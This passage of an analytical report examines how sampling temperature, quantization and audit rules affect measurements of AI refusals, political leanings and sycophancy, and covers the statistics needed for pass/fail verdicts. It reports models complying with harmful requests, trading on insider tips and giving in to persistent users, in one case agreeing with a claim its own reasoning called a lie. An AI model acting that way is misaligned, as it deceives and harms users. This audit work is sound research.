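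They calculated each expected score from the probabilities of the four possible answers, so they could recompute the results at any temperature from 0 to 2, and did so for the four largest models. Like Miller, they separated variation from the model's uncertainty about its answer from variation due to the prompt, which here means how the auditor happened to ask.

Total variation stayed roughly flat as the temperature changed, but most of it came from the model's uncertainty at high temperatures, and more of it came from the prompts at low temperatures. Across the two company names, for example, the variance of a single decision is 0.25 under greedy decoding and 0.23 at both T = 0.7 and T = 1. The name accounts for all of that variance under greedy decoding, 23% at T = 0.7 and 13% at T = 1. Debevc and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding can look more stable than it is, because it hides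 the model's uncertainty, which appears instead as dependence on the prompt.

The sweep also gives evidence on whether a model keeps to an assigned character. At T = 1, personas could move the larger models' scores a long way. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on the economic axis as itself, +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics and −7.42 as a Marxist. As the temperature rose, the differences between personas shrank in all four models and on both axes. Higher temperatures flatten the answer probabilities, which pulls every persona's score towards the centre, much as it pulls personality scores towards the midpoint.

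The Gemma family's curves were nearly flat, while the Qwen family's were steep, especially on the social axis. Debevc and colleagues suggest that post-training left Gemma overconfident, so that its answers at T = 1 are close to its greedy answers.

They recommend T = 1, partly because they say it maximises the political signal. Their own curves do not support this, since the differences between personas are largest at T = 0 and shrink as temperature rises. The better argument for T = 1 is that the result depends less on one choice of wording, though this matters less to an auditor who averages over hundreds of wordings, as they did.

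A multiple-choice test measures what a model endorses, not how it writes. *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) examined written answers. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. The documents in this study came from about 1,100 research articles on COVID-19 treatments, some of which promoted drugs that health regulators had not approved. Four models answered questions at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the researchers measured how closely the answers resembled texts typical of each side.

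The answers resembled the retrieved documents most at moderate temperatures and less at low ones. Lowering the temperature might therefore make the answers echo the documents' slant a little less. But similarity of vocabulary and meaning is an indirect measure of ideology, because a text can share many words with an article on hydroxychloroquine and still disagree with it.

Everyday preferences seem steadier. Huang, Diggans and colleagues found that their main results for travel, restaurants and products held across temperatures and under greedy decoding. But the models stated their probabilities as numbers, so the sampler only affected how they reported their preferences. Sampling settings could have a larger effect on a model that makes one choice at a time.

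### Refusing harmful requests

Researchers can test refusals more broadly than with a single scenario, because they have large collections of harmful requests. For *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen used 876 requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with five random seeds at each temperature. Each model therefore gave 20 replies per request, for a total of 70,080 replies across the four models. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

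Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of replies to a request that have the most common label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, which gives an index of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. The maximum is 1, when every reply has the same label, and Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

A simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of requests whose five replies at one temperature did not all get the same label.

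| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

The flip rate more than doubled between T = 0 and T = 1, but full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that replies at that temperature may be less coherent and fail to deliver what the user asked for. Alternatively, some full answers may have become partial ones, which the compliance figure does not count.

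A request counts as flipped if even one of its five replies differs from the rest, so the flip rate can be high even when few replies deviate. If each reply independently had a 4% chance of departing from a refusal, 18% of requests would flip over five seeds and 56% over twenty. Flip rates are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of replies per request.

Some of the flips at T = 0 came from the judge. Larsen checked this by finding requests where all five replies were identical, character for character, so any disagreement in the labels had to be the judge's error. The judge gave conflicting labels on one of the 643 such requests for Llama and nine of the 154 for Qwen 2.5.

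At least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0, or 11%, were therefore judge errors. The true number is probably higher, since the check covers less than a fifth of the requests. If the judge had been equally unreliable on all 876, it would have produced about 51 flips by itself, or 63% of the total. The same calculation for Llama gives only one or two of about 45. Both projections are uncertain, because requests that always get an identical reply may be easier or harder to judge than the rest. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably increased its errors.

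Judge error is a less likely explanation for the increase with temperature, because the judge's settings were the same throughout. It could still contribute if the replies at T = 1 were harder to classify. When Larsen kept only the replies on which Claude and a second judge agreed, the share of requests that flipped at least once across the 20 settings fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. That comparison covers only the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models, because both judges labelled replies from only those two.

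Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar split between decisions and averages in a larger group of models. They also tested quantization, which compresses a model by storing its parameters with fewer bits. People who run open-weight models on their own computers often use compressed copies, so an audit of the original models may not describe the versions they use. The study tested nine models at three levels of precision (16, 8 and 4 bits) and six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged the replies, which numbered about 322,000.

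At T = 1, measured decision instability reached 53.0% in a vulnerable model, even where the average success rate of harmful requests changed only modestly. Compressing the models to 4 bits left that rate the same or lower in seven of the nine. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest model, where the rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Prasad and Pal also found that combining a high temperature with compression mostly did no more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Their index of the extra harm, which is positive when the combination is worse than the sum, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. An auditor with a limited budget could reasonably test compression at one temperature and temperature at one precision, and save the combined test for models whose refusals are already weak.

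Temperature sometimes changes average scores. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. The higher temperature always raised the average harmfulness score in the Llama-based models and had no discernible effect in the Mistral-based ones. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's refusals, which may leave more requests where the choice between refusing and answering is close.

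### Flattery and giving in to pressure

A model can also fail by telling users what they want to hear. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether models abandon a correct answer when a user keeps disagreeing. Each conversation starts with a question that contains a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. A second model plays a sincere but mistaken user who adds a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. The tested model "collapses" when it asserts the false claim as generally true, but not when it only apologises or stops discussing the facts.

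They repeated 100 of these conversations with DeepSeek V4 Pro at four temperatures.

| Requested temperature | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns | Average turn of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 91% | 8.0 |
| 0.3 | 45% | 93% | 8.5 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 92% | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 47% | 91% | 8.8 |

The averages in the last column count a conversation without a collapse as 25 turns. The 25-turn rates are so close to 100% that temperature could raise them only slightly. The 5-turn rates could rise or fall, and 100 conversations per setting are enough to detect an effect of 15 or 20 points, though perhaps not one of 5.

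However, the four temperatures may never have taken effect. DeepSeek's own interface ignores temperature when the model reasons before answering, and an example conversation in the paper shows V4 Pro's reasoning. If Tang and colleagues ran the sweep through that interface with reasoning on, the four rows are repeats of the same test.

The numbers are consistent with this suspicion but don't prove it. A 50% collapse rate over five turns corresponds to about 13% per turn. If each turn were an independent two-way choice and the temperature in use really was 0.6, the odds formula would predict five-turn collapse rates of zero under greedy decoding, 10% at T = 0.3 and 75% at T = 1. The measured rates do not follow this pattern at all.

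Another explanation is that collapse rarely depends on a close choice between replies. After enough pressure, agreeing may become the model's most likely reply, and then greedy decoding will produce it too. The models' reasoning gives this some support. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position was still present in the reasoning in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning identified agreement as a lie, and the model agreed anyway. If a model has already reached a decision in its reasoning, the sampler can change little in the reply. Rerunning the sweep on downloaded weights, where the temperature certainly applies, would distinguish the two explanations.

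Outcomes also varied with conversation length and the user's tactics. At a requested temperature of 0.6, the collapse rate rose from 50% at the 5th turn to 92% at the 25th. Across the tested models, replies weakened after 80% of the turns that appealed to pity and after 25% of those that only repeated the disagreement. The differences between tactics are associations, since the simulated user chose its tactics as it went along.

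*Beacon* (2025) measured sycophancy with a 75-item multiple-choice test. Each item contains a user's message and two possible replies, and the model has to choose the reply that shows stronger reasoning. People had already marked one reply in each pair as better, and the other tends to please the user at the expense of substance.

| Model | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 94.7% | 81.3% |
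| Mixtral 8×7B | 96.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 93.3% | 92.0% | 18.7% |

Between T = 0.5 and T = 1, GPT-4o and Gemma each got one more item wrong, which is no evidence of an effect. At T = 2, Gemma scored only 18.7%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so most of the errors must have a cause other than guessing. *Beacon* attributes the drop to incoherent replies that did not name an option. An auditor who scored every unusable reply as sycophantic would have mistaken a formatting failure for a change in character.

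The test also has models judge replies instead of writing their own, and a model that recognises flattery can still produce it. No published sweep appears to have measured warmth or candour in open conversation, where many phrasings can express these traits and temperature might have more influence.

### Which models respond, and how far one scenario carries

How close a model's decision is to a tie seems to be the best predictor of how much temperature affects it. Among Larsen's prompts, the 112 requests for copyrighted text had an average stability index of 0.57 and 89% were unstable, while the 15 requests about self-harm averaged 0.99 and none was unstable. Training probably gives models a much clearer rule about self-harm than about quoting song lyrics. In all four models, requests that the model fully complied with more often tended to be less stable.

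The effect of sampling settings also depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are. In Larsen's tests, Gemma 3 had the lowest flip rate at every temperature. In the political tests, its curves were nearly flat, while Qwen 3 was more sensitive. Overconfidence would explain both Gemma results. It makes a model's conduct more repeatable, whether or not that conduct is good.

Otherwise, a model's family is a poor guide to how temperature affects its behavior. Mistral's rate fell as temperature rose in the insider-trading scenario, but rates did not change in the Mistral-based models that researchers had trained further. DeepSeek's rate rose by nearly 50 points in that scenario and stayed flat under pressure from a mistaken user, although the interface may have ignored the temperature setting in the second case. The versions also differ, and models with the same name can have quite different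 training.

A model that behaves steadily in one situation may not behave steadily, or well, in another. Claude and GPT models almost never traded on the merger tip. In Tang and colleagues' conversations, however, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the false claim within five turns in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 25%. These figures include a few questions that the models got wrong from the start, and Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge. Even so, the results show that a model that reliably refuses to break a clear law may still give in to a persistent user.

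The insider-trading study shows that temperature can change how often a model makes a serious decision by tens of percentage points. It doesn't show how common such large effects are, because it tested only one scenario, in which the model may have been almost evenly split between its options. An auditor would conclude that a model's refusals are unstable after testing only a request for song lyrics, but stable after testing only a request about self-harm.

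Running one scenario thousands of times would not solve this. Suppose the effect of moving from T = 0 to T = 1 varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points. Measuring a single scenario, however precisely, would then give the average effect only to within about 39 points either way. Measuring 25 scenarios drawn at random would narrow that to about 8.

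## How the choice of settings changes a pass or fail verdict

A model can pass or fail the same criterion depending on which setting the auditor tests, even when nobody disputes the measurements. For the mixed audit of 90 easy and 10 hard prompts, the odds formula gives the true deviation rates, free of sampling error. They are 10% under greedy decoding, 8.7% at T = 0.5, 11.5% at T = 1 and 22.8% at T = 2. In a hypothetical deployment, the pass threshold is 11%, the default is T = 1, and operators can select any temperature from 0 to 2. In this deployment, 70% of all replies come from T = 1, 20% from T = 0.5 and 10% from greedy decoding.

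| Rule | Rate | Verdict | Claim that the verdict supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeatable setting (greedy) | 10% | Pass | The model's most predictable replies to these prompts stay within the threshold |
| Deployed default (T = 1) | 11.5% | Fail | People who leave the settings alone get too many deviations |
| Worst selectable setting (T = 2) | 22.8% | Fail | An operator can choose a setting that breaks the threshold |
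| Usage-weighted average | 10.8% | Pass | Across all replies now in use, deviations stay within the threshold |

All four verdicts are correct, but shortening one of them to "the model passes" can mislead readers. A customer who reads that about the greedy result may assume it covers the default settings, where the model fails. An operator who relies on the average and then picks T = 2 will get about twice the permitted rate.

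The model passes on the average only because nobody in the example uses T = 2. If operators moved 2% of all replies from T = 1 to T = 2, the average would rise just above 11% and the model would fail, with no change to its weights. The default and worst-case verdicts would stay the same.

The model fails under all four rules if the threshold is below 10% and passes under all four if it is above 22.8%. Between those values, the verdict depends on the rule, so the auditor should fix the rule at the same time as the threshold.

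### How many replies a verdict needs

Real auditors have to estimate the rates, and they need a lot of data when the true rate is close to the threshold. Suppose an auditor tests the model at T = 1 with 1,000 prompts drawn from the same mix, one reply each. The true rate is 11.5%, but the measured rate will be 11% or lower in about a third of such audits. The auditor would need about 24,500 replies to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate is above 11%.

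The auditor also has to decide whether a model passes when the data are inconclusive. Suppose the limit is 11% and 100 of 1,000 replies break the criterion. The measured rate is 10%, but the data are compatible with a true rate as high as 11.7% (a one-sided 95% bound). The model passes if the auditor fails only models shown to be above the limit, but not if the auditor passes only models shown to be below it.

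For rare deviations, the simplest plan is to require a clean sample, meaning one with no deviations. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no deviations in n independent replies is (1 − r)^n. At r = 1%, this chance first drops below 5% at n = 299, so 299 clean replies show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the same calculation for tests that try to provoke harmful output. A threshold of 0.1% requires 2,995 clean replies, and each further tenfold reduction in the threshold requires about ten times as many.

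An auditor who tests several settings is more likely to clear at least one by luck. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% at each of five settings, and the auditor clears any setting that produces 299 clean replies. The chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 22%. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of settings, leaving 1% for each. Each setting then needs 459 clean replies, or 2,295 in all. With those, the auditor can publish a bound for each setting with 95% confidence that all five hold.

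An auditor who wants only a single verdict on the whole set needs just 299 per setting. The set passes only if every setting gives a clean sample, and a setting whose true rate is 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of giving one. Auditors need the larger figure if they clear settings one at a time, for instance to tell operators which temperatures are safe to use.

A test that allows no deviations will often fail a model that meets the threshold. A model with a true deviation rate of 0.5% is well within a 1% threshold, but it would produce 299 replies without a deviation only 22% of the time. The auditor can allow for a few deviations by collecting more replies.

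| Deviations allowed | Replies to show a rate below 1% at one setting | Replies at each of five settings, with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 | 473 | 662 |
| 2 | 628 | 838 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,001 |

The auditor has to pick a row before starting. An auditor who plans for 299 replies, finds one deviation and then extends the sample to 473 has given the model two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5%.

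### Repeated draws from the same prompts

These sample sizes assume that the replies are independent draws from the full range of situations the criterion covers. Repeated replies to one prompt don't meet this assumption, because a prompt that produces one failure will probably produce more. Suppose an auditor runs 15 prompts 20 times each and gets 300 replies without flattery. If every prompt either always or never produces flattery, the audit contains only 15 separate observations, which rule out only flattery rates above 18%.

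Most prompts fall between these extremes. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation between single replies that comes from differences between prompts. With m replies to each prompt, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

In the mixed audit at T = 1, ρ is 0.37. With 20 replies per prompt, the design effect is 8.1, so 1,000 replies to 50 prompts estimate the rate about as precisely as one reply to each of 123 prompts.

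Kaur advises against putting this smaller effective sample size straight into the clean-sample calculation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of seeing no deviations. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own deviation rate, works better. For the 15 prompts with 20 clean replies each, a ρ of 0.1 gives an upper bound of about 1.8%. The auditor therefore could not claim a rate below 1%, despite having more than 299 clean replies.

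Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect scores on a school mathematics test. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. Error bars that treated the problems as independent were about as wide in both cases, and with 10 templates, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Results on software tasks from the same code repository were much less correlated, with a typical ρ below 0.04, so an auditor needs to measure the correlation rather than assume a standard value. A flattery audit whose prompts are made by filling in a few templates ("Here is my [poem, plan, code]. What do you think?") could resemble the mathematics test, even if no two prompts are identical.

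Ordinary statistical corrections work poorly when there are few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues compared several ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Qiu got good results for single-attempt scores by estimating ρ from earlier tests on other problems and widening the intervals accordingly. An auditor could do the same using results from last year's prompts.

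In the example with 15 prompts, the 300 clean replies show a rate below 1% on those prompts, but few readers of an audit care about 15 particular prompts.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, shows how counting prompts instead of responses can leave a verdict undecided. The card reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses met that description. The number was between 4 and 20, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. If the threshold were 1% per response, it would be unclear from the published figures whether the model passed.

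### Why a measured worst case reads too high

The worst-case rule introduces its own upward bias, because the setting with the highest measured rate ranks highest partly by chance. Suppose the true rate is 1% at all five settings and the auditor collects 300 independent replies at each. Each setting will produce three deviations on average, but the highest of the five counts will average 5.1, which gives a measured worst case of 1.7%. In 89% of such audits, at least one setting will have a measured rate above 1%.

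Testing more settings makes the bias larger. With 20 settings instead of five, the expected maximum is 2.2%. An auditor who tests more settings will therefore tend to report a worse result for the same model, which puts developers at a disadvantage when their models get the closest scrutiny.

The same bias inflates the top scores on public leaderboards, where readers look at the best of many noisy results. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the top scores in 14 rankings of language models were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. They calculated that halving the bias takes about four times as many test items.

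Using separate samples takes less work. The auditor finds the worst setting on one sample, then measures the rate at that setting on a fresh sample and reports only the second result. In the example, 300 more replies at the chosen setting would give a rate of 1% on average. When Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks, the leader's score averaged 2.38 points away from its score on the other half, mostly because of the bias from choosing and measuring on the same sample.

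The fresh sample needs new prompts as well as new replies. A setting can look worst because of the particular prompts that happened to be in the first sample, and reusing them would repeat that bias in the second measurement. For tests of ability, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends adjusting prompts and settings on one set of items and reporting results from another. It describes failing to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The guidance excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which would include character audits, but the statistical reason applies equally to them.

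A fresh sample removes the upward bias, but the auditor may still measure the wrong setting. Suppose the true rate is 2% at one setting and 1% at the other four. A search with 300 replies per setting would pick the 2% setting only about 64% of the time. The fresh measurement would then average about 1.6%, which is accurate for the settings chosen but lower than the true worst case of 2%.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, studied the same trade-off in business experiments where a company adopts the best-performing version of a product. When the versions were close, methods that separate choosing the winner from measuring it gave the least biased estimates. When one version was far ahead, the uncorrected result did best, because luck rarely changed the winner and splitting the data only made the estimate noisier. In the mixed audit, the rate at T = 2 is so far above the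 others that the first sample would nearly always identify it. A fresh sample matters more when the settings have similar rates, but the auditor seldom knows beforehand whether they do.

### Matching the rule to the severity of a breach

The choice between an average and a worst case should depend on how much harm one breach does. An assistant that is slightly too effusive about a poem does little harm, and the total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of such replies, so a usage-weighted average measures it. If a model failed because it gushes at a temperature almost nobody uses, the public would learn little about the product, and developers would feel pressure to fix a trivial problem before a common one.

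For a criterion such as "never encourages a user to self-harm", where a single breach can do irreversible damage, the auditor should require the upper bound on the breach rate to be below the threshold at every selectable setting, including those with little current use. Suppose the model breaks the criterion in 5% of relevant conversations at one setting, which accounts for 1% of use, and never elsewhere. The average breach rate is only 0.05%, but if an operator using that setting became popular, the average could rise twentyfold or more before anyone repeated the audit.

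A strict enough limit on the average breach rate caps the expected number of breaches, so it could also protect people from severe harms if the auditor knew how often each setting is used and those shares stayed fixed. But any operator who can change the temperature can change the shares. A limit met at every tested setting holds for any mix of those settings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science draws a similar distinction when it suggests average scores for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

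Severity should also determine how much evidence a pass requires. Kaur derives this from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose a regulator thinks a model's rate of harmful replies is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and only the lower rate is acceptable. If a wrongful release is ten times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the regulator needs 458 replies with none harmful before approving the model. If it is a hundred times as bad, the regulator needs 915.

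The pass rule should be set for each criterion rather than for a whole trait, because failures within one trait can differ in severity. Overpraising a haiku is flattery, but only a matter of tone. Agreeing with someone who plans to stop taking essential medication is also a kind of flattery, and it could kill them. A specification that covers both needs two criteria with separate prompts, with the haiku criterion judged by an average and the medication criterion by a bound that must hold at every setting.

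### The objection from cost

Testing every setting multiplies the number of replies needed. At a threshold of 0.1%, one criterion takes 2,995 clean replies at one setting and 14,975 at five, even for a single overall verdict. An audit of 30 criteria at five settings would need about 450,000 replies, and a judge would have to read each one. Under greedy decoding, each of the 2,995 replies also needs its own prompt, because repeating a prompt adds no information.

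Matching the rule for each criterion to the severity of the harm removes most of the replies required. If 3 of the 30 criteria concern severe harm and the other 27 can be judged by an average over 1,000 replies each, the total falls to about 72,000. For most leading closed models, which now have only one sampling setting, the total is about 36,000, though testing different levels of reasoning effort could raise it. If the plan allows no deviations, the auditor can also start with the setting that looks worst and stop at the first confirmed deviation. Stopping early this way can only fail a model, so it does not increase the risk of a false pass.

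Better prompts can reduce the number of replies needed by more than testing fewer settings does. Kaur gives the example of a campaign, a series of attempts by a skilled tester, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the failure rate being tested is 0.1%, one failed campaign is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 clean replies to ordinary prompts. The tester must also try the campaign on a model known to break the criterion, because a method that never works would produce a clean result too. A campaign counts as one trial, however many messages the tester sends. It gives evidence about whether the model will break the criterion under pressure, but no estimate of how often it does so in ordinary use.

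Auditors cannot afford to sample enough replies to confirm that a harm is extremely rare. Showing that its rate is below 0.001% takes nearly 300,000 replies at one setting, none of them harmful. For harms that must be rarer than that, the auditor should publish the upper bound the data support and rely on other evidence to show that the rate is low enough.

### What a report must state

Most published results lack the details needed to interpret them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compiled more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and grouped them by model, benchmark and measure. Of these groups, 93.9% had no reported temperature and 95.6% had no reported limit on reply length. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed for a rerun, and the developers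 had filled in none.

Naming an open-weight model does not fully specify what was tested, because the host can change more than the default temperature. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) notes that a provider may compress, watermark or retrain the model it advertises. *compar:IA* (2026), by the operators of a French government service that compares chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision copies without saying so.

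Reports should document the judge as fully as the model, especially in tests for rare deviations. If a judge misses half of all real breaches, 299 clean verdicts show only that the true rate is below 2%. If it wrongly flags 1% of good replies, a model that never deviates has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 299 replies. Asking the same judge again does little to catch these errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an answer by one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes. Human reviewers should therefore check the flagged replies and a random sample of the others.

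A reader needs the following to interpret a deviation rate:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact identifier, the test dates and, for downloaded weights, the numerical precision |
| Host | The company or software that ran the model, and any intermediary |
| Settings requested | Temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort, length limit and system prompt, with "default" written out as a value where the provider publishes one |
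| Settings confirmed | How the auditor checked that each setting took effect, or a statement that nobody checked |
| Prompts and repeats | The number of prompts, the replies to each, the number of deviations and unreadable replies, and ρ if there were repeats |
| Judge | Its version, host and settings, the rubric and cut-off, the verdicts per reply, and its agreement with people |
| Rule | The threshold, the settings covered, how the auditor combined them, and when the auditor fixed these choices |

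The number of repeats needs its own entry because a single reply can misrepresent how the model usually answers a prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, the label from a single reply matched the majority label from 20 replies for 92.4% of harmful requests. Using three replies raised the match rate to 95%.

A short entry with these details can support a precise claim. Suppose an auditor tests a dated version of a closed model through its developer's interface, which accepts only a temperature of 1.0. The auditor sends 628 separately written prompts once each, and human reviewers confirm two deviations and find none that the judge missed. If the plan allowed two deviations from the start, a reader can check from the earlier table that the deviation rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, for that version at its only sampling setting and the stated reasoning effort.
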